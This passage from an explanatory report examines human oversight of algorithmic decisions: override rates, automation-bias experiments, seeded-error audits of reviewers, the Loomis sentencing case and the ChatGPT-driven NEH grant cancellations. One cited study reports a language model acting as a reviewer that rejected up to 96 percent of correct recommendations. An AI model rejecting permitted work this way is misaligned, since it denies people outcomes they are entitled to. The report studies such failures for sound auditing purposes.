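De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the allegation and look up the family's records themselves. The zeros affected the score, but the correct information was still in the data system. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool showed only a score. If it had listed the inputs, workers might have noticed the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

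The two workflows also differed in what happened if a person did nothing. A Polish profile stood unless the counsellor changed it, whereas a hotline worker had to decide what to do about every call. Disagreeing with a score while making a decision takes less initiative than reopening a result the computer has already produced.

The county has since repaired the fault, and the data cover only the tool's first 17 months. The researchers ask whether staff who start after the launch, and so have never screened calls without a score, would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, study how agreement between decisions and scores at a child abuse hotline varies with the worker's experience.

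### Wrong by whose standard?

The rejected flags also show how much the formula depends on what counts as an error. Suppose the tool had miscalculated 50 of every 1,000 flags. At the rates in the 2020 paper, workers would have rejected 340 flags, of which about 21 were miscalculated and about 319 were calculated correctly. If all the rejections of correctly calculated flags counted as mistakes, the workers would have done far more harm than good.

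But a correctly calculated score doesn't mean that an investigation is necessary. The score measures long-term risk from administrative data, and the county expected workers to also consider things like what the caller said and whether someone had recently investigated the family. The county also had limited staff, which probably explains why workers investigated around 45 percent of cases both before and after the launch. When there are too many flagged calls to investigate, a worker has to turn some down even if she believes every score.

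A reviewer should therefore define an error by what should have happened to the person, rather than by what the model would have calculated from clean data. Nobody can fully check Allegheny County's rejected calls by that standard, because social workers visited only the families whose calls the hotline forwarded. Outcomes are also missing for insurance denials that nobody appeals, and in both settings these are the cases where a mistake would be hardest to notice.

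### What an override rate needs beside it

As with the insurance denials, an auditor could estimate the error rate from a random sample. If experienced counsellors interviewed 400 people again without seeing the computer's result and disagreed with it in 40 cases, the error rate would be about 10 percent, give or take three points. Even if the rate were 7 percent, the original counsellors, who changed 0.58 percent of profiles, could have corrected at most about 8 percent of the errors. This assumes that the second group of counsellors is right, so the auditor should also check how often they agree with each other.

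The error rate gives only an upper limit for *c*. To calculate *c* and *f* themselves, the auditor also has to know how many of the overrides were right. This is cheap to find out when overrides are rare. Out of 10,000 profiles there are only 58 to examine. If 40 of these changes were right and 18 wrong, and 1,000 profiles were wrong to begin with, counsellors corrected 4 percent of the errors and spoiled 0.2 percent of the correct profiles. After all the interviews and written justifications, 978 people would still have a wrong profile. (Seeded errors, wrong outputs placed on purpose among real ones, measure *c* more directly.)

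An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. If each Polish counsellor had profiled 234 people, the rate of 0.58 percent would mean 1.4 changes per counsellor. If those changes had been spread at random, about 74 percent of counsellors would have made at least one, but only 49.3 percent did. The numbers are rough because counsellors did not all profile the same number of people, but they suggest that some counsellors changed profiles fairly readily and many never did, so an unemployed person's chance of a change depended on who conducted the interview.

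The override rate can vary just as much between types of case. In Poland, the people with the most to lose were those the program put in profile III. Their override rate could have been anywhere from zero, if every override moved someone between the other two profiles, to 1.8 percent, three times the average, if every override concerned someone in profile III.

In Allegheny County, the workers' decisions also changed who was investigated. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the tool alone, selecting the same share of calls overall, would have selected 66 percent of calls involving Black children and 51 percent of other calls. The workers selected 62 percent and 53 percent. This narrowed the gap from 15 percentage points to 9, a change that a single override rate would not show.

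Reviewers may also use a score only when it is very high or very low. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Disagreement with a mid-range score is therefore little evidence that anyone would contradict a score of 20. To find out, an auditor has to calculate the override rate separately for the highest scores, which may include only a few dozen wrong ones to learn from.

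## Experiments with wrong AI answers: do people refuse them?

In an experiment, researchers can choose which AI answers are wrong and who sees them, which they can't do when they study a real fault like the one in Allegheny County. Recent experiments with doctors, recruiters, lenders and military cadets have found everything from heavy deference to the AI to frequent disagreement with it.

### Automation bias and its opposite

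Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medical decisions, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can work in two ways. A welfare clerk may see a score of 87 and not open the bank statements, because the computer seems to have checked them already. Or she may read them, find nothing suspicious and still suspend the benefit, because she assumes the model has information she doesn't. Extra time would help in the first case, but probably not in the second.

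A person who agrees with an AI's wrong answer isn't necessarily biased, since she might have made the same mistake alone. Experiments therefore compare her answers with those people give when they have no AI or when the AI is right. In a real office, this comparison is often impossible because nobody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the right outcome depends on which idea of fairness the overseer should apply.

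Some people instead reject good advice because it comes from a computer, a tendency researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Someone who rejected every output would never follow a wrong one, so a useful experiment has to measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had reached 96 percent accuracy in validation, but they had edited its advice to introduce errors. Each physician heard four blocks of ten recordings. The advice was correct for 90 percent of the recordings in the first block, then 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. In the last block,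 the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians classified 81 percent of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58 percent in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians refused the advice 58 percent of the time. They also rejected some good advice in the first block, where someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 90 percent.

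After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline. Many physicians had corrected individual answers without realising that the system was broken. Overriding a diagnosis protects only that patient, and a physician who doesn't notice the malfunction has no reason to stop the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice it, because they can monitor results across many patients.

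### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half of the physicians classify each recording before they saw the advice, then letting them revise their answer. The other half saw the advice first.

Judging first didn't help. In the last block, the physicians who had judged first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent in the other group. With 24 people in each group, the gap's margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

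The accuracy of the physicians' first answers stayed about the same in all four blocks, so the later recordings were not noticeably harder. As the advice got worse, however, their final answers became less accurate than their first ones, so some physicians evidently abandoned correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

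Having a doctor record her judgment before she sees the AI's advice helps a reviewer, whether or not it improves her decisions. If the software stores both her first and final answers, the log can show that she wrote "abnormal" and changed it to "normal" twenty seconds after the AI disagreed, which is good evidence that the AI's output became the final rationale. If she sees the advice first, the log contains only her final answer, and the reviewer can't tell what she would have concluded alone.

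The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants described as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants judged each case from a single recording, without examining a patient. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched images. In some ways the task was also easier than hospital work, because participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and had no patients waiting.

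### Other experiments with doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

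A 2026 preprint, reported by Hudes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, tested how 225 physicians responded to AI advice deliberately steered towards a harmful choice. The physicians read case descriptions of patients in neurological intensive care. They made a harmful choice in 49.4 percent of the targeted decisions when the advice was manipulated, and in 2.0 percent when it wasn't. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and advice designed to cause harm may be harder to resist than advice from an ordinary malfunction.

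Training may not be enough either. The newsletter AI-Rx reports on a trial of 44 physicians who had 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half of them received ChatGPT suggestions with errors planted in three of six cases. The newsletter concludes that the training did not prevent automation bias.

The share of errors attributed to automation bias does not measure how often people follow wrong AI advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans, with and without AI. The study attributed 45.5 percent of the errors they made with the AI to automation bias. If that meant 10 errors out of 22, the percentage would be the same whether the AI had been wrong 12 times or 200 times. The clinicians would have followed about 83 percent of its wrong advice in the first case and 5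 percent in the second.

### People who kept their own answer

Other groups have resisted wrong advice much better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Participants made their own identification, then saw a recommendation and could switch. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation 143 times (9.0 percent), and cadets did so 20 times (3.9 percent).

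Part of this resistance was a general reluctance to take advice. Both groups ignored correct recommendations more often than they accepted wrong ones, and the cadets did not seem any more open to good advice than the public. The participants made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, but so did half of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, so judging first can't alone explain why the two experiments had such different results.

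People who often disagree with an AI aren't necessarily independent of it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. They would mostly have earned more in the experiment by following the AI, and the researchers attribute their choices to algorithm aversion.

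The discriminatory AI still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with this AI favoured men, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Suppose a recruiter compares a man and a woman 100 times. She picks the woman 52 times on her own, but only 47 times with an AI that always recommends the man. Her override rate is high, at 47 percent, but five fewer women get the job because of the AI. A reviewer can detect this effect only by comparing her choices with those that she or similar recruiters make without the AI.

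*BiasLab* (2026) cites another hiring experiment in which people chose evenly between groups without AI, but chose a racially biased AI's preferred candidates up to 90 percent of the time when they used it.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that many participants don't care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also experts, so expertise isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

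*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Common performance incentives made no difference to how well they did, which is another reason to doubt that motivation explains everything. Participants corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort. This supports the earlier concern about the immigration official who has to explain only her rejections.

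According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A reviewer therefore can't apply a percentage from a laboratory study of heart sounds to a welfare office. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case. Such proof requires testing the overseers in their own workplace.

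### Putting known errors into a real queue

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes such a test for any executive who counts human oversight as a safeguard. The test puts known errors among the real outputs and measures how often reviewers catch them. In the invented welfare office, clerks confirm or return cases that a model has flagged for undeclared income, and an auditor could test them by adding known errors to their queues.

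The file must contain enough evidence to reveal each error. The auditor might invent a claimant whose bank statements show only the wages he has declared, and give him a score of 87. She should first show the file, without the score, to several experienced clerks and use it only if nearly all of them would leave the benefit unchanged. Otherwise a clerk's wrong answer might only mean that the case was too difficult. She also has to check that the clerks she tests can open the same statements. If they see only a name and a score, the information condition fails, and she doesn't need seeds to prove it.

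Clerks may know that the office runs tests, but they mustn't be able to recognise a seeded test case. The invented claimant needs an ordinary name and a plausible history, and the case should arrive in a normal batch during a busy week. If all the seeded cases have a score of 87 or come from the same street, clerks will soon spot the pattern. Their supervisor shouldn't know which cases are seeded, because she might warn them.

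Seeds must not harm anyone. An invented claimant can't be harmed, but a copy of a real claim could affect the real claimant if the software matches the two records. Someone outside the team should therefore keep a list of the seeds and remove them all before Thursday at noon, when the office sends the payment list to the bank and the payments can no longer be reversed. If a seed uses a real claim, the software should keep paying that person by default, in case someone forgets to remove the seed.

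After the clerk clicks to return a seed, the auditor should check, as with the dummy claimant, that the name is back on the draft payment list before she removes the seed. A test that records only clicks would count a refusal as a success even if it had no effect.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

A clerk can notice an error and still confirm the suspension, so the auditor should score detection and refusal separately. She can add a field for doubts to every case, which clerks fill in before they choose a button. The field itself may make clerks more attentive, so the office should keep it after the test or the auditor should run part of the test without it. For 100 seeds, the results might look like this:

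| | Returned | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk named the error | 60 | 20 |
| Clerk did not name the error | 5 | 15 |

The clerks detected 80 errors but returned only 65 cases. They knowingly let 20 errors through, so the auditor should ask whether the rules allowed them to return those cases and what would have happened to them if they had. The 15 cases in which they neither named the error nor returned the case suggest a lack of time or training, or automation bias. The five cases returned for some other reason are weak evidence of oversight, because the clerk might have been suspicious of everything that day.

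The auditor also needs to include flags she knows are correct. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show why in *Beyond Accuracy*, although they tested language models as reviewers, not people. They gave five models recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and always included the evidence of the violation. The models caught at least 99 percent of the errors on average, and named the broken requirement in 98 percent of those cases. Judged only by the errors it caught, one model would have looked like an excellent overseer, but it also rejected up to 96 percent of the correct recommendations.

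### How many seeds are enough

Suppose the clerks reject 95 percent of errors like these in the long run. If the seeds are independent of one another, the chance that the clerks reject all *n* of them is

0.95ⁿ

For 58 seeds this is 5.1 percent, and for 59 it is 4.9 percent. If the clerks' true rate were below 95 percent, a perfect score on 59 seeds would be even less likely. An auditor who sees 59 rejections out of 59 can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the clerks reject at least 95 percent of such errors. The same calculation gives the number of seeds for other standards, and a slightly longer one allows for a single miss:

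| Rejection rate to be shown | Seeds needed with no miss | Seeds needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor has to choose in advance how many seeds to use and how many misses to allow. If she adds seeds whenever the clerks miss one, or repeats the test until they pass, the stated confidence no longer holds.

Requiring clerks to reject all 59 seeds is strict. Clerks who reject 98 percent of errors, well above the standard, would still miss at least one about seven times out of ten. After one miss, the true rate could still be above 95 percent, but the test hasn't shown that it is. Allowing one miss in 93 seeds is fairer to good clerks but makes the test longer. Bad oversight is easier to detect, since reviewers who refused 58 percent of wrong advice, like the physicians in the last block, would let about 25 of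 59 seeds through.

Like an average override rate, a result for the whole office can hide a clerk who never refuses. If 24 of 25 clerks reject every error and the other confirms everything, the office averages 96 percent and meets the standard. To show that each clerk meets the standard, the auditor would need 59 seeds per clerk, or 1,475 altogether. At one seed per hundred cases, a clerk who handles 400 cases a day would see 59 seeds in about 15 working days.

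### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

An auditor can plant only errors she understands, and the model's real errors may be subtler. She can make the planted errors more realistic by copying past mistakes found on appeal or recreating a known data fault, but this leaves out mistakes nobody has discovered. Clerks who catch planted payslip errors might still miss two people's records wrongly merged into one.

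A poor result on obvious errors is more informative than a good one. If clerks suspend a benefit even though the payslip in front of them contradicts the score, they are unlikely to do better when the contradiction is hidden in six months of bank entries. The test is therefore better at showing that oversight fails than at showing that it works for every kind of error.

### Staff who know about the test

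Clerks who expect a test may read more carefully than usual, so a test that lasts a single week probably makes the office look better than it is. A permanent programme that plants a few wrong answers every week reduces this problem, because the extra care becomes part of normal work. But the office can rely on the result only while the programme continues.

A reviewer can detect this effect using logs from before the programme, just as they can with an auditor's visit. This matters when the reviewer is investigating an old decision, because a good test result in September is weak evidence about a suspension in March, particularly if the office changed the screen or hired more staff in between.

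### When people fail to refuse

A failed test shows that people did not refuse, but they may still have been able to. To find out why they didn't, the auditor can change one condition at a time. Suppose clerks with their normal workload return 20 of 50 seeded cases, while similar clerks with ten minutes per case return 45 of 50. Lack of time was then the main obstacle. If the second group also returns only 20, the auditor could next tell the clerks that disagreeing with the score is a permitted reason to return a case, or exclude returned cases from their performance targets.

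Guidance and legal risk can both affect whether people override an AI. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Doctors may also have a legal reason to go along with an AI they think is wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research which found that disagreeing with the AI could put them at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. If a test seeded with wrong AI answers promises doctors immunity, it removes this risk, so doctors might refuse more often in the test than in ordinary practice.

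If clerks still confirm the seeds when they have the file, enough time, a working button and nothing to fear, they could have refused and didn't. Oversight in that office is still nominal, and giving the clerks more powers won't fix it. Neely recommends setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. For example, the office could decide before the test that if clerks return fewer than 80 percent of the seeds, a flag will no longer be enough to suspend a benefit.

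## Sentencing and grant terminations: finding the reason behind a decision

An auditor can put wrong answers into an upcoming queue, but someone reviewing a single past decision has to rely on what people wrote and said about it. American judges and government agencies normally have to give reasons for their decisions, and in two cases courts had to determine what part a computer's output had played in those reasons. In one, a Wisconsin judge had seen a risk score before he sentenced a man. In the other, officials in Washington had copied answers from ChatGPT into the spreadsheets they used to cancel research grants.

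### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea deal, the judge could still consider the dismissed charges. The maximum sentence was seventeen and a half years.

FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* reproduces the state supreme court's opinions in the case. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis with an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk measures. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the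 sentence is, but the prosecution urged the judge to use them.

The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the score because Northpointe keeps its method secret, that COMPAS describes groups and not individuals, and that it takes gender into account. The judge refused and said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

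In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score, but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". One justice wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

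It's hard to say which side of that line the Loomis judge fell on, since he named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The majority concluded that he had given the score little or no weight, citing the sentencing transcript, in which he discussed the other factors at length, and his later statement about the sentence. Loomis's position was also weak because Wisconsin law required him to prove reliance on an improper factor by clear and convincing evidence, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

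### Reasons written afterwards

A judge can almost always satisfy the requirement to name other factors, because most people who face prison have committed a serious crime, have a criminal record, or both. A judge swayed by the score can list these facts in good faith, even after making up his mind. The Loomis judge said that the score had made no difference, but only after Loomis had challenged the sentence and the judge had a reason to defend it.

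Judges' stated reasons may reveal little about whether a risk score changed their decision. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 judges read the same case file, 50 with a high risk score and 50 with a low one. Of those who see the high score, 45 choose prison, compared with 30 of those who see the low one. If a high score never makes a judge more lenient, about 15 of the 45 would not have chosen prison had they seen the low score. But all 45 can truthfully write that the crime was serious and the defendant's record poor. A reviewer can't tell the 15 from the other 30 by their reasons, and the 15 may not know that the score changed their decision.

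Written reasons make an appeal possible, which is a good argument for requiring them. A second justice in *Loomis* wanted judges to discuss a risk tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, partly so that appeal courts have something to review. An appeal court can then check whether the facts are right and whether the law allows the judge to use them. It can also catch a judge who has no reason besides the score. But even if the court finds the reasons true and lawful, it still doesn't know whether they produced the sentence.

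### From a prompt to a termination letter

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, museums and educational projects. In April 2025 it appeared to cancel more than 1,400 grants, worth over 100 million dollars. Grant recipients and scholarly associations sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed how the cancellations happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

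President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 by its connection to these subjects (low, medium, high or not applicable), but did not cancel any grants as part of this review.

On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created in January. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, the agency sent the two men its staff's ratings.

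Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted the short descriptions to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert recordings.

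Fox combined the answers with the staff's ratings in spreadsheets that had a yes-or-no column and a column headed "DEI Rationale". The spreadsheets went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

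DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, which went out under McDonald's name in the first three days of April. McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature himself. Fox sent the letters from an address outside the agency. One version stated that the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and failed to comply with the grant agreement. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and DOGE had not examined whether any recipient had broken the agreement. About 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel, and about 40 were kept.

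### Who could have objected

McDonald was legally in charge of the grants, and he objected before most of the letters went out, but he could not save the grants he wanted to keep. The day before, Fox had written that DOGE would prefer him to "remain on our side" but that he should say if he was "no longer interested". McMahon took this to mean that the terminations would go ahead with or without McDonald. McDonald also didn't know that a chatbot had written the rationales, so he had less reason to check them.

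Most other people had no chance to object. The agency's chief information officer told one recipient that staff like him hadn't realised it was happening. The recipients found out from a letter that gave no explanation they could dispute and claimed that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notice.

Fox and Cavanaugh could have disregarded any of ChatGPT's answers, and they could have asked to read the applications, which the agency had. They were the people best placed to refuse the answers, but they had also wanted them. They were in a hurry, largely by choice. Fox had told McDonald about "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the phrase was a tactic to speed things up.

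### What the government said and what the court held

The government first presented 27 documents to the court as the complete record of the decision. None of them mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which turned up about 3,700 more. Without that order, she would have had the staff's ratings and a letter with the chairman's name on it, which together look like an ordinary agency decision.

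The government's lawyers argued that the cancellations lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending. They said that McDonald had made the decisions, and that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon rejected these arguments on 7 May 2026. She ruled without a trial because she found that the evidence left no real dispute about the facts. She held that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

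ChatGPT, in her words, was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", which amounts to saying that they were advisory. But neither he nor the government could name a single grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had labelled as DEI and terminated. If Fox had overruled ChatGPT even once in a hundred times, there should have been about ten examples, and the government had every reason to find one. (Wisconsin's corrections department, by comparison, predicts that its staff will disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases.)

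The ruling does not bar agencies from using ChatGPT. McMahon's objections to the viewpoint test and to DOGE's lack of authority would apply equally if Fox had sorted the grants by hand. But the government could not avoid responsibility for a classification by saying that software had produced it.

She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The Free Speech Center reports that the agency has since begun to restore the grants. This comes too late for some people, including one scholar who lost a fellowship that depended on agency funding and others who had arranged unpaid leave around their grants.

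Both courts heard an official explain a decision after someone had challenged it. The Wisconsin court accepted the judge's explanation, which matched the transcript of the sentencing. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon did not believe him, because he had written the opposite in an email and could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. A later explanation is most credible when it matches something the person wrote or said before the challenge.

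### Four tests of final rationale

The German "draws strongly" test asks how a lender normally uses a score. To find out whether an AI output was the final rationale for a single decision, a reviewer can apply four tests:

| Test | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Did a person record a reason before seeing the output? | Dated notes and drafts, and a log of when the person opened the output |
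| Sufficiency | Do the other grounds carry the result alone? | The file without the output, the rules for the decision, and similar cases decided without AI |
| Counterfactual | Would a different output have changed the result? | Cases that differ only in the output, or new decision-makers who receive an altered file |
| Copying | Do the reasons repeat the output? | The original output and every document between it and the final letter |

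### Which came first

The source of the reason varied from grant to grant within a single campaign. Staff had rated some grants "not applicable", meaning they had no connection to DEI, and the contrary label appeared only after ChatGPT had answered. That is strong evidence that the DEI rationale came from ChatGPT. But Fox had put some grants on his "Craziest" list before he met the agency's leaders. His objection to those came first, so ChatGPT could at most have supplied wording for it.

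The test is inconclusive for Loomis because the score came attached to the report that the judge used to prepare for sentencing, and the opinions mention no earlier note of what he thought. Judges could easily create this evidence if the court clerk withheld the score until they had written down a provisional sentence.

An early reason can mislead a reviewer because the person may have abandoned it later, as some physicians in the heart-sound experiment did. A reviewer can also mistake a desire for a particular result for a reason. On 12 March, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with about 322 million dollars left to pay out. The list shows that DOGE wanted to recover the money before it had any of ChatGPT's answers, but it contains no objection to any particular project.

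### Whether the other grounds were enough

Without the score, the judge in Loomis could consider the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's long criminal record, his poor record under supervision and the dismissed charges from the shooting, which the judge treated as an aggravating factor. The lawyer's concession makes it hard to argue that these factors could not support the sentence.

Passing this test shows that the sentence would have been lawful without COMPAS, but not that the judge would have imposed it. Wisconsin law let the judge choose anything from probation to seventeen and a half years, so the same facts could also have supported a much lighter sentence.

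A reviewer should also check whether the other reasons for a decision are independent of the AI's output. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who treats the score and the record as separate reasons counts many of the same facts twice. Loomis's assessment listed twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge said the score had reinforced his view of that history, but a score based mainly on that history could do little to confirm it.

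In the grant case, the result depends on which grounds the reviewer includes. Without ChatGPT's answers, the "not applicable" grants have no recorded fault of their own. No findings supported the letter's claim that they broke the grant agreement. The remaining ground is the wish to undo the previous administration's choices. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh", which would have been enough to cancel every grant. Although a court may disregard a ground that the law doesn't permit, a reviewer who wants to know what caused the decision has to include it.

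### What a different answer would have changed

The grant counts give a rough check of whether a "no" from ChatGPT would have saved a grant. McMahon found that DOGE terminated the 1,057 labelled grants because of the DEI label alone. About 420 of the roughly 1,477 grants on the lists to cancel must therefore have lacked that label. Only about 40 grants survived. Even if none of the survivors had the label, only about 40 of 460 unlabelled grants were spared, or 9 percent.

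A "no" from ChatGPT would therefore probably not have helped most recipients. This estimate is crude, because the two counts may not cover exactly the same grants, and the survivors were mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon may still be right that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 grants because of the label, since DOGE could have acted on that ground even if it had another. But if wanting a clean slate would have been enough anyway, ChatGPT's answers were stated reasons for a result DOGE already wanted, not the final rationale for most of these terminations. The answers were not advice either, because there is no sign that anyone weighed them.

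For Loomis, the only direct evidence is the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same. Researchers could give other judges his file with different scores, as in the invented experiment, and estimate how often the score matters. That estimate would not show how the score affected the original judge's decision. Judges who read about twelve arrests next to a low risk score might also suspect a mistake and ignore the score.

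Rerunning the software may not reproduce Fox's results, because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question and the version Fox used may no longer be available. A reviewer who gets a "no" today has not shown that Fox could have got one in March 2025. Repeating the question with "mainly" in place of "at all" might still show how many of the answers depended on Fox's wording.

### Copied reasons

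The rationales in Fox's spreadsheets were ChatGPT's own sentences, and some still ended in the hashtag "#DEI". The termination letters contained none of this text, so a reviewer who compared only the letters with ChatGPT's answers would have found no copying. To apply the test, a reviewer needs the internal documents that the government initially left out.

The Loomis judge repeated the COMPAS result and said where it came from, but his other reasons came from the file and the hearing. The test can be unfair to a judge like him because his openness about the score counts against him. A judge who follows the score without mentioning it leaves a reviewer nothing to compare. The concession by Loomis's lawyer suggests that the silent judge would also have been safer from appeal.

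An official who pastes the software's sentence into a decision may still have studied the application and agreed with the software, copying the wording only to save time. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, which he called "inherently related to DEI". But he said this under questioning in the lawsuit, so it is weak evidence that he had considered the project before he cancelled its grant.

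Fox and Cavanaugh never opened the applications, so they could hardly have added details of their own, such as a remark about an applicant's methods or budget. They also left ChatGPT's mistakes in place. For a grant to digitise old books with movable flaps, ChatGPT's rationale was that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald testified that this mischaracterised the grant. An error copied unchanged from the output into the official reasons is much stronger evidence that nobody checked than shared wording is.

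## Weapons: seconds to veto an irreversible act

Nobody can undo a missile strike on an aircraft the way a court can order an agency to restore a grant. A person who wants to refuse the strike must do so before impact, sometimes within a minute. Whether they can do so in time depends largely on what the weapon does if nobody intervenes.

### Consent and veto

A system can wait for a person's approval before it acts (*consent*), or act unless a person stops it (*veto*). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both arrangements in Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. An operator has to authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back more than 35 years.

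| What the operator does | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Fires | Fires |
| Refuses in time | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Freezes, or is looking elsewhere | Does not fire | Fires |
| Makes up her mind to refuse, but too late | Does not fire | Fires |
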